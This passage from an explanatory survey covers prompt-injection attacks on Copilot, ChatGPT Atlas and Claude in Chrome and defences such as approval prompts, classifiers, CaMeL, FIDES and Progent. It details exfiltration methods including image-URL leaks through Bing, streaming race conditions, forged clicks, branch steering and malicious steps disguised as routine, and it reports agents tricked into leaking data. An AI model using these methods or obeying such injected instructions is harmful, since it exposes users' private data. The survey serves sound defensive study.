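Copilot Personal had two protections against sending data to an outside server. It usually refused to open an address without a good reason, so the Varonis researchers disguised the request as a puzzle about identifying a bird. It also removed private data from the address before opening it, but only for the first web request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, the researchers asked Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. The first request went out without the phrase, and the second included it. Varonis guesses that Microsoft limited the check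 to save time.

The attacker's server could reply to each request with the next instruction. In the demonstration, it sent questions about the time, the user's location, and what Copilot knew about the user, then a request for a summary of the last conversation. None of these appeared in the original link, so inspecting it would not have revealed what the attacker wanted. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the theft continued after the victim closed the chat.

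OpenAI's crawler-based rule, described the same month Varonis published Reprompt, would have paused each of these requests, including the second, to ask for confirmation.

Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Varonis had by then reported a related chain, which it published after Microsoft fixed it on 18 August. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) explains that an ordinary prompt link now only filled in the text box, and the user had to submit the prompt. Adding an undocumented setting to the link made the prompt run immediately. The researchers learned of the setting from Copilot's explanation of why prompts could not run by themselves.

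### SearchLeak: cleaning that came too late

Varonis found that prompt links also worked in Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches a company's mail, meetings and files. According to Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), a victim who clicked such a link, which pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, started a search of their own mailbox on the attacker's behalf.

The XPIA classifier probably gave little protection, because it examines content from third parties and this text arrived where the user's own question belongs.

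The prompt made Copilot find an email and put its subject line, where some services put login codes, into the URL of an image. To block images in answers, Microsoft's software wrapped the finished answer in a code block, which makes the browser show any image instruction as plain text. But Copilot displays its answer while the model is still writing it. The browser requested the image as soon as the instruction appeared, so the subject line was sent before the software wrapped the answer.

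This is a *race condition*, a fault in which the outcome depends on which of two processes finishes first. Varonis recommends cleaning each piece of text before the browser receives it, which would remove the race.

The content security policy still blocked pictures from the attacker's server, so the researchers again needed a permitted server that would fetch an outside address. They used Bing, whose search-by-image feature downloads a picture from any address it is given. Bing's domain was already on the list that Ravia published in 2025, so an attacker who had read it had only a few services to try next. Microsoft had closed the Teams route but evidently had not found every other permitted service that could fetch outside addresses.

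Varonis advises security teams to check their lists of permitted domains for any that fetch URLs on request. This is sound advice for companies that build their own assistants, but only Microsoft can change Copilot's list or the services on it.

Microsoft's 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates SearchLeak "critical" but scores it only 6.5. SearchLeak scores lower than EchoLeak partly because it requires the user to click. Without that requirement, the scoring formula would give 7.5, the same as the National Vulnerability Database's score for EchoLeak. Microsoft again recorded no exploitation and no need for customers to act.

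| Chain | Entry point | Layers passed | Exit | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email that Copilot retrieves | Injection classifier, link removal, content security policy | A picture requested through Teams | May 2025 |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal only) | A prompt in a link, with one click | Reluctance to open addresses, removal of private data | Copilot's own web requests | January 2026 |
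| SearchLeak | A prompt in a link, with one click | Cleaning of the answer, content security policy | A picture requested through Bing | By 4 June 2026 |

### Planning for injections that succeed

A month after the EchoLeak advisory, Microsoft (2025) published its general strategy against indirect prompt injection. It divides defences into probabilistic ones, such as classifiers, and deterministic ones, which are fixed rules. Microsoft prefers fixed rules and considers reliable detection of injections an unsolved research problem. It therefore says it does not rely on blocking every injection and designs its products so that a successful one does no harm. Its guidance for other developers tells them to assume that indirect prompt injection is "inevitable".

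The probabilistic part includes the classifier and *Spotlighting*, which marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's instructions. The software can put random markers around the text, insert a special character between words, or convert the text into an encoding such as Base64, which the model can still read. The system prompt includes an instruction not to obey anything marked this way.

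Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and keep Copilot from using them, which reduces what an attacker can steal through any injection. It also blocks known ways of sending data out, such as pictures and certain untrusted links. Where neither measure is enough, it requires the user's approval. For instance, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

Much of this was not new in July 2025. Microsoft had restricted pictures in Bing Chat two years earlier, and EchoLeak had just defeated filters of the kind the strategy recommends. The repairs brought more specific changes. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping pictures and footnote-style links from outside content, and reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of some of Copilot's answers. Microsoft also promised to treat each report as a sign of a wider class of flaws and to look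 for variants.

On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The EchoLeak team, now part of Cato Networks, developed them using AI agents to write and test the malicious emails. In TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), the researchers say Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one "presented as a routine business requirement". This resembles the wording trick used in 2025.

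One chain again put data in an image URL and had Bing fetch it. Microsoft did not explain in its SearchLeak advisory how it fixed that flaw, so it may have fixed the link or the late cleaning and left Bing's fetching unchanged. Cato may also have found a different Bing service. Either way, this was the third time in two years that data had left Copilot through a permitted Microsoft server that fetched external URLs.

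The other two chains did not need the chat window to load anything, so link removal and the browser's list did not stop them. In one, Copilot wrote the data into a web address inside a new Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file. A background service that processes saved files then opened the address, possibly after the conversation had ended. In the other, code in Copilot's sandbox sent the data directly to an outside server, although Microsoft's documentation, like OpenAI's and Amazon's before it, described outgoing traffic as blocked.

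According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the fixes to 17 September for the sandbox, 11 November for the documents and 15 November for Bing. Cato knew of no affected customers but judged that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak.

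## Browser agents: user approval and forged clicks (2025–2026)

A *browser agent* reads pages, types and clicks in a browser where the user is already logged in, so websites treat its actions as the user's own. It can send an email itself, a step Microsoft leaves to the user when Copilot drafts one. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, working through the browser lets Claude use sites that have no connector, such as internal dashboards and vendor portals.

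Rules about links do little to restrain such an agent. If it forwards a tax document from the user's webmail, the browser contacts only the mail provider, so a link check would find nothing wrong. The harm depends on which button the agent presses and which recipient it enters. Anthropic points out that every page, advertisement and script the agent encounters could carry malicious instructions, and that the agent has many ways to act on them.

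Companies therefore fell back on asking the user. When Anthropic began testing its Chrome extension in August 2025, it called permissions the "first line of defense" against prompt injection. Users chose which sites Claude could work on, and Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying or sharing personal data. OpenAI's Atlas browser, released that October, had a "Watch Mode" to keep users aware of what the agent did on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025). It also had a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. This protects even inattentive users, but it rules out most of the tasks people want a browser agent to do.

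### OpenAI's search for attacks on Atlas

In December 2025 OpenAI updated the Atlas agent after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injections. Like the later GPT-Red, this attacker learned from its successes. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft, often several times, before finalizing it. OpenAI does not show outsiders the full reasoning, and it hopes this advantage will let it find attacks before they do.

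In OpenAI's example, the attacker planted an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against attacks like this one and gave it to all Atlas users. OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

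In the same post, OpenAI admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved and compared it to scams aimed at people. It asked users to stay logged out where possible, give narrow instructions, and review confirmation requests carefully. OpenAI designs its agents to request confirmation before they send an email, but it doesn't mention whether the agent did so before sending the resignation. A user expecting an out-of-office message might have approved a vaguely worded request to send an email.

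### The click that nobody made

The flaw in Claude for Chrome, which did not involve fooling the model, grew out of ClaudeBleed, an earlier flaw that the security company LayerX reported in April 2026. Browser extensions are small add-on programs, many of which can run code on the websites a user visits. Anthropic's extension accepted commands from any code running on claude.ai, without checking whether the code came from Anthropic or another extension. In May, Anthropic restricted these outside commands to nine fixed tasks. Three were practice exercises, three operated the websites of DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

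Another security company, Manifold Security, found that other extensions could still start those tasks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic's extension began a task when it detected a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers mark every click as coming from a person or from a script, but the extension did not check the mark. A second extension could therefore create the button, generate a click on it, and have Claude open with the Gmail task loaded. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the May repair limited which tasks could be requested without restricting who could request them.

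In Wu and colleagues' terms, the system needed a constraint on the transfer from the web page to the extension. Their study would not have covered this transfer, because the mistake happened before the model received anything.

Safety training gave the model almost no reason to refuse the prompt. Anthropic had written it, it asked for something users want every day, and it arrived as a request from the user. Even a model that ranked its instructions perfectly would have obeyed. The attack worked the same way whether the user had selected Opus, Sonnet or Fable, and training of the kind OpenAI gave the Atlas agent would not have prevented it.

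Because the first click could be forged, the approval box was the only working check that the user wanted the task. In the default mode, "Ask before acting", Claude could not read the mail until the user clicked the box, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. "Act without asking" mode had no box, so the forged click was enough for Claude to read the mail, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6 in that mode.

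Even so, 9.6 looks high for the forged click alone. The victim had to have installed a malicious extension, and the attacker could not choose where the information went because the prompts were fixed. The Hacker News describes how another extension could start a task, but not how it could collect the results. To steal data, the attacker would presumably need a second attack, such as an email with hidden instructions already in the inbox. The forged click would then let the attacker choose when Claude read it.

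Manifold also found that Claude's side panel read its permission mode from its own URL, so a URL that set the right mode would open the panel with every approval switched off. A red warning appeared only once the session was running. Attackers could not exploit this directly because only the extension could create that URL, but a later bug might let them.

Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the forged click under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It also said the extension used the special address only for tasks the user had already allowed to run unattended. Anthropic marked the ClaudeBleed report as resolved before 9 June. On 7 July Manifold found the same code in the current release, eight versions later, and The Hacker News confirmed this by unpacking the extension.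 The researchers proposed a one-line fix, but there was no patch as of 14 July. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes ClaudeBleed as closed, but it is unclear whether that includes the forged click.

### Approval that an attacker cannot give

An approval protects the user only if an attacker can't supply it. GPT-4 with plugins had accepted text in a web page as the user's consent, and LayerX got past the Claude extension's confirmations similarly, using a script to repeat that the user agreed. The extension did not tie the approval to a particular action. LayerX recommends that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once.

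Moving the approval request from the conversation to a button helps only if other software can't click the button. In *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026), an extension clicked approval buttons that Anthropic had displayed in an ordinary web page for a feature it is now retiring. The side panel is a better place for these buttons because the browser isolates it from web pages and other extensions. That isolation is a fixed rule and held in LayerX's tests, but LayerX found a way to open a second panel that didn't ask for approval.

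An approval can also allow more than the user intended. *Approval Laundering* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes permissions that carry over into a later session or pass to a second agent that the user never approved. In other cases, the agent runs the command the user saw, but that command starts another program that the approval prompt did not mention.

### What the user needs to see

LayerX changed the labels on a web page so that Claude mistook a file-sharing button for something harmless. If Claude had then described the action to the user, the description would have been wrong too. The text of an approval request should therefore come from software that records the pending action, not from the agent's description.

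This is harder in a browser than with a connector. When an agent sends mail through a connector, software can read the recipient and the attachment from the tool call. A click on a web page contains neither, and its effect depends on the website's code.

An approval request can be accurate and still mislead the user. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A malicious note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The request shows the correct recipient and an ordinary file name, but nothing in it shows that the file contains what the user wanted to keep private.

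The researchers tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer saw one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
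| The details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor, without stating whether this broke the rule. Most of the improvement came from giving volunteers more facts. The further gain from organising those facts was 10 fewer unsafe approvals out of 120, but after statistical adjustment the result was also compatible with no gain.

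People using the best prompt still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though they spent half a minute on each decision and knew that judging requests was their only task. In ordinary use, far fewer than half of all requests are malicious, so people have less reason to stay alert.

### Approval fatigue

Frequent requests make this worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The largest experiment on it used Anthropic's coding agent rather than a browser agent, but the approval prompts work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about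 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than usual. But real users of the product approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and 62 per cent have at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about commands. One reason may be the number of prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents, and 80 of them involved users who let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Another category, with 31 reports, involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects.

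Showing users fewer approval prompts does not necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who were asked to approve each action individually let about 40 per cent of the seven through. A second group, who first wrote rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things, saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18 and let about 60 per cent through.

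The second group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and a person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. They may have trusted the requests more because they had written the rules. Some may also have liked what the agent proposed, since these actions were not attacks. Reducing the number of prompts is useful only if the remaining ones stand out as important.

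According to Anthropic's data, users of its coding agent reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual actions. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure their vigilance against attacks, because people often reject a plan when they want the work done differently. The older version of Claude's browser panel presented a plan with a list of websites before it started. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the newer panel no longer does this and, in manual mode, asks before each action.

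### Letting a classifier approve

Most companies have tried to remove the user from routine decisions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer either frequent prompts or automatic review that users could not inspect or control. The researchers found no way for users to set permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

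Anthropic made its Chrome extension generally available in August 2026 with automatic approval, now the default in the newer panel. A classifier compares each action with the user's original request and blocks those that don't match. "Act without asking" is now called "Skip all approvals". Some actions, such as entering sensitive information into a website, still require the user's permission in every mode, and Anthropic forbids others, including purchases and permanent deletions.

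In the coding experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw, or 89 per cent. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer to the classifier would have raised the total to just 943. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since fewer interruptions make its product more attractive, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. In Yan's study, by contrast, automatic review blocked slightly less than people who approved each action. The task may explain the difference, because software can recognise a clearly dangerous command more easily than an unwanted but ordinary purchase.

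On Anthropic's current browsing test, injections that reached Opus 5 succeeded 3.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards and never with both the classifier and a scanner for incoming text. For Fable 5, the rate with both was 0.3 per cent. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* still advises people to use a separate browser profile without access to bank, health or government accounts. Like Atlas's logged-out mode, a separate profile protects those accounts by keeping their logins from the agent.

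The classifier would probably not have stopped the forged click. It assumes the request came from the user and checks whether the agent's actions match it, and reading the inbox matches a request to read the inbox. The extension would have to check the click to find out whether a person made the request.

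## Systems that enforce rules outside the model: CaMeL and its relatives

Companies added most of the fixed rules described so far after researchers had found leaks. Some researchers have instead tried to design agents that stay safe even when an injection fools the model. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives the simplest rule of this kind, which is that an agent should never combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode comes close to following this rule by removing most of the ways to send data out.

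Willison notes that vendors usually blocked the route by which data could leave after each report, but that people who combine tools from different makers have no vendor to do this for them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting assistants to tools, encourages such combinations. A single tool can also be enough to expose private data. GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports, which anybody can write, read a user's private code, and publish proposed changes that outsiders can see.

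Anyone can check whether an agent follows this rule from a list of its tools, without judging any text. But the rule forbids a great deal, including any assistant that both reads and answers mail. It also addresses only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete files can do damage without private data or an outside channel. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a broader approach by 11 researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere. They hold that untrusted input must never be able to trigger a consequential action, and they accept that the resulting agents cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

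### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control, the older branch of security from which Wu and colleagues took their model, is more selective. It allows private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one system but restricts where each piece of data may go. Software attaches two labels to every value. The secrecy label lists who may read the value, and the trust label lists where it came from. When a program computes a new value *z* from *x* and *y*, the new value inherits the restrictions of both:

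readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)

Suppose a summary draws on a salary list that only Ann may read and on a supplier's email that Ann and Bob may read. Then only Ann may read the summary, and the supplier counts as one of its sources.

The software can then enforce two rules. Secret data may go only to people on its list of readers, and data from an untrusted source may not decide a consequential action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the second rule to a model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977, in which a program that reads untrusted data becomes as untrusted as the data and may no longer change anything more trusted.

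This rule would stop most of an ordinary agent's work after it read its first web page. The agent keeps everything in one context, so anything it writes after reading the page might depend on the page. The software would have to label all of that text untrusted, even an email the user dictated word for word. A useful system therefore has to keep the model that makes decisions from reading the page.

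### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, builds on a design Willison proposed in 2023, in which a privileged model plans and a quarantined model reads. The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a label of the kind just described. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) goes through an example from Google DeepMind's paper. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

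The privileged model receives only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one step at a time.

| Step in the program | What carries it out | What the interpreter records about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the latest meeting notes | Notes tool | It came from the notes |
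| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | It came from the notes |
| Extract Bob's address | Quarantined model, which has to return an email address | It came from the notes |
| Fetch the document with that name | File storage tool | Who may read it, and that the notes determined the choice |
| Send the document to that address | Email tool, if the policy allows it | – |

The results stay in the interpreter as variables, and the privileged model never sees them. The quarantined model reads the notes but has no tools. If an attacker hides an instruction in the notes to forward the whole inbox, the quarantined model may treat it as legitimate, but the program contains no step that forwards an inbox. The attacker can only make the quarantined model return a false name or address.

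The CaMeL paper pointed out, and Willison acknowledged, that a false address would have been enough to defeat his original design. Every step of the plan would have been correct, but the document would have gone to the attacker. To address this, CaMeL runs a *policy* before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy as a Python function that receives the requested call, its arguments and their labels, and returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason. A sensible email policy would let a document go only to a trusted address or to someone already allowed to read it. The attacker's address came from the notes and doesn't belong to anyone on the document's list of readers, so the interpreter stops and can ask the user, even if neither model notices anything suspicious.

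The separation also helps protect privacy. The company that runs the privileged model sees the request but not the notes or the document. Extracting a name or an address is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model could do it on the user's own computer.

CaMeL checks each policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a long task can fail at its last step and waste the work of all the earlier ones. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the plan before it starts. It converts the program into a finite set of states and uses a standard verification tool to search every path through them for a violation. If the tool finds one, the privileged model receives that path and tries to repair the plan. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, for example that an agent must eventually close every incident ticket it opens. However, it assumes a loop may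 repeat any number of times, so it rejects some safe plans.

### What an attacker can still change

CaMeL guarantees *control-flow integrity*, which means that untrusted data cannot add a step to the plan. An attacker can still have some influence over the data that passes through the steps. For example, somebody who edits the meeting notes can leave Bob's address unchanged but replace the document's name. If Bob has permission to read the substitute, the policy allows the system to send it, and Bob gets last year's budget instead of this year's.

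The attacker can also choose between branches that the plan already contains. If the program emails the whole team when the notes mention a deadline, the attacker can trigger the email by putting a false deadline in the notes. CaMeL does not protect the content of an answer either, so a poisoned web page can still produce a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers explicitly left this problem out of their aims.

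Some ordinary requests, such as following an installation guide, don't fit the design because the guide has to determine the steps and CaMeL's privileged model isn't allowed to read it. A request to add an email to the calendar if it contains an invitation is easier, because the plan can include both outcomes. But a stranger's email still determines whether a consequential action happens, and CaMeL handles this by asking the user.

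The labels can fail to record that untrusted data influenced a value. Suppose a program sets a variable to "pay" and changes it to "don't pay" only if a web page reports a problem. If the page reports none, the program never makes the change, and the variable may keep its trusted label even though whoever wrote the page has in effect decided its value. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues acknowledge in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that CaMeL's interpreter has this gap, which other researchers had found, and that their own extension inherits it.

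CaMeL's designers also demonstrated two ways to leak information through the program's behaviour instead of its data. One uses errors. For instance, an attacker could make a program crash if a private value has a certain property, then watch whether the program's next request arrives. Each crash or request reveals at most one bit, so the leak is slow. OpenAI's rule on public addresses does not prevent this kind of slow leak either.

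### FIDES, Progent and IsolateGPT

Other systems place the rule elsewhere. The table shows what each would do if an attacker put a false address for Bob in the notes.

| System | What its software enforces | Effect on the false address |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A plan fixed in advance, and labels on all data | Stops the email because the address came from the notes and its owner may not read the document |
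| FIDES | Labels on all data, with a plan made step by step | Can stop the email for the same reason |
| Progent | A list of permitted tools and arguments | Stops the email if the address is not on the list |
| IsolateGPT | Separation between connected apps | Controls what the notes app may pass to the mail app |

FIDES, a system by Microsoft researchers, calls its planning model again after every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains that FIDES hides the tools' results from that model, so the model can choose the next action without reading what a stranger wrote.

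Progent leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call before it runs. It applies the old security principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. For a request to pay the rent, for example, the rules might permit only one payment to one account. Progent can be added to an existing agent through a proxy, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent. But the proxy does not track where an argument came from. If the attacker replaces Bob's address with that of another permitted recipient, Progent cannot detect that the choice came from a doctored file.

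IsolateGPT runs each connected app in its own environment, so one app's text does not automatically reach another. This addresses the weakness that, in 2023, let a web page opened by one ChatGPT plugin trigger another plugin.

A newer system, *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), combines several of these ideas. Immediately before each tool call, it traces which untrusted data may have influenced the call and checks whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. On eight benchmarks it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14, while the agents' task completion rates fell by at most three percentage points. However, the formal guarantee applies to a stricter version than the one tested. The tested version can restore calls that one of its two checks has blocked. An adaptive attacker's search failed on all 30 targets, but a test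 this small is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05).

### AgentDojo and the price of protection

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an office with email, calendar and files; a Slack workspace; a bank account; and a travel agency. It contains 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, and 35 attacker goals, such as sending money elsewhere. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 tests. (An earlier version had 629.) In each test, the benchmark hides an injection in something that a tool returns, then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal.

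Narisetty and colleagues collected the published scores. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks under attack, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected agent, and none of the injections it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. FIDES has no comparable headline figure.

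These tests probably overstate how well systems that isolate the planner work, because AgentDojo's requests mostly specify the task completely. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentPI, with five kinds of task in which the agent has to decide what to do from what it finds, for example in a configuration file. They tested eight defences, and none was at once trustworthy, useful and fast. Those that controlled the agent's actions could enforce strict limits, but cost up to three times as much to run as an unprotected agent or refused complex tasks early.

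Stronger models lose less task success under CaMeL, but they still lose some. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that each required several agents to work together. Success fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because the model had to commit to a plan before it had seen any data. An ordinary agent that discovers a missing file can look for it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already includes that possibility. In other cases, an agent that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued with the wrong figures.

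CaMeL also needs better tool documentation than an ordinary agent. An ordinary agent's model can work out the structure of a tool's output by reading it, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write code for output it will never see. The researchers therefore had to describe the format of everything the tools return. This is tedious, but developers have to do it only once for each tool.

### When one protected agent calls another

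Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, one of which receives the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's guarantee does not carry over to such a team, even if every agent in it uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where an attacker had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never read that instruction, because the interpreter kept the database's contents in a variable. But the coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into a message to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the message as a request from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction, added an email step to its plan, and sent the applicants'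 details to the attacker.

The text gained authority when it passed from one component to another, as it had when ChatGPT's browsing model passed a web page's instructions to the main model. Each agent obeyed its own rules, but nothing constrained the transfer between them. The researchers also proved that if a team has more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool, and can handle a reasonable range of requests, some request will let untrusted text into an agent's instructions.

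Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends every message between agents through an instruction channel, which the receiving agent's privileged model may read, and a data channel, which is hidden from that model. The interpreter keeps anything that depends on a tool's output out of the instruction channel.

They tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 36.1 per cent of tests on GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With CaMeL running separately in each agent, the rates fell to 0.5 and 0.4 per cent, and every attack that still succeeded went through another agent's instructions. With multi-CaMeL, no attack succeeded on any of the five models.

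The newer models had much less to gain. Without any protection, 1.5 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show immunity, because the benchmark's attacks are fixed and adaptive attackers in a large public contest broke every leading model included. Still, on this benchmark, GPT-5.5 would complete fewer tasks with CaMeL, and CaMeL would prevent no attacks. The argument for using it with such models depends on attacks outside the benchmark.

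The zeros also mean less than they seem to, because the researchers ran CaMeL without any policies. The interpreter kept attackers from adding steps but did not check where data went, so the document in the earlier example would have gone to the false address for Bob.

### Plans for a screen that the planner cannot see

A browser agent normally looks at the screen before every click, which CaMeL's privileged model is not allowed to do. Foerster and colleagues got around this by having the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything the agent might encounter. At each branch point, the program has a separate vision model describe the screen, checks the description against a prediction, such as that a cookie banner is visible, and takes the corresponding branch.

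These plans contained an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of each plan consisted of alternatives that the agent did not need. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop programs, the protected agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. Some smaller models improved by up to 19 per cent, presumably because the method forced them to check the screen before acting.

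The attacker keeps more influence here than with email. Almost every plan for the web includes a step to dismiss cookie banners, so the researchers built an advertisement that looked like one. The vision model mistook the ad for a banner, and the program clicked on it and landed on the attacker's website. Control-flow integrity held because the click was part of the plan. The researchers call this attack *branch steering*.

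Policies are little help because software can't tell from a click's coordinates what the click will do, which is also a problem for approval requests in a browser. Foerster and colleagues instead tried two checks: comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and using a second vision model. They then devised attacks on both, and they expect any defence against branch steering to be probabilistic.

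### An attacker who knows the rules

The twelve defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later broke had also looked strong in fixed tests. Narisetty and colleagues therefore ran an adaptive test of Progent in June 2026. They work for LaunchSafe, which is developing security tools for agents on the same principle, so they had some interest in Progent doing well.

They attacked the one part of Progent that isn't a fixed rule. Ordinary software checks the tool calls, but a language model writes the list of permissions and can extend it after reading what the tools return. The researchers disguised the malicious action as a routine, already authorised part of the task, in the hope that this model would permit it. Both the agent and the model that wrote the permissions were Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. They ran everything three times, with these average results:

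| Setting | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Attack success, Progent and adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. The researchers suspect that the polite disguise made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, and that this hurt the attack more than any extra permissions helped it. If so, the low success rate partly reflects a weak attack. Progent's developers had found success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2 per cent when they attacked the same component with GPT-4o writing the permissions, which is a little more reassuring.

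Progent did best in banking, where successful attacks fell by nine tenths and the agent completed as many tasks as before. On Slack, Progent blocked many attacks but also more than half of the useful work. The defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. In the office setting, the small model ignored the injections even without Progent, so the test measured only the defence's overhead.

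One simple attack on one weak model does not show that fixed rules withstand adaptive attackers. The researchers tested neither optimised attack strings nor attacks that reach their goal using only permitted actions. The second approach is more worrying because it resembles what worked on deployed products. ZombieAgent, for example, opened only addresses that ChatGPT's rule allowed.

### Two controls that did not help in a terminal

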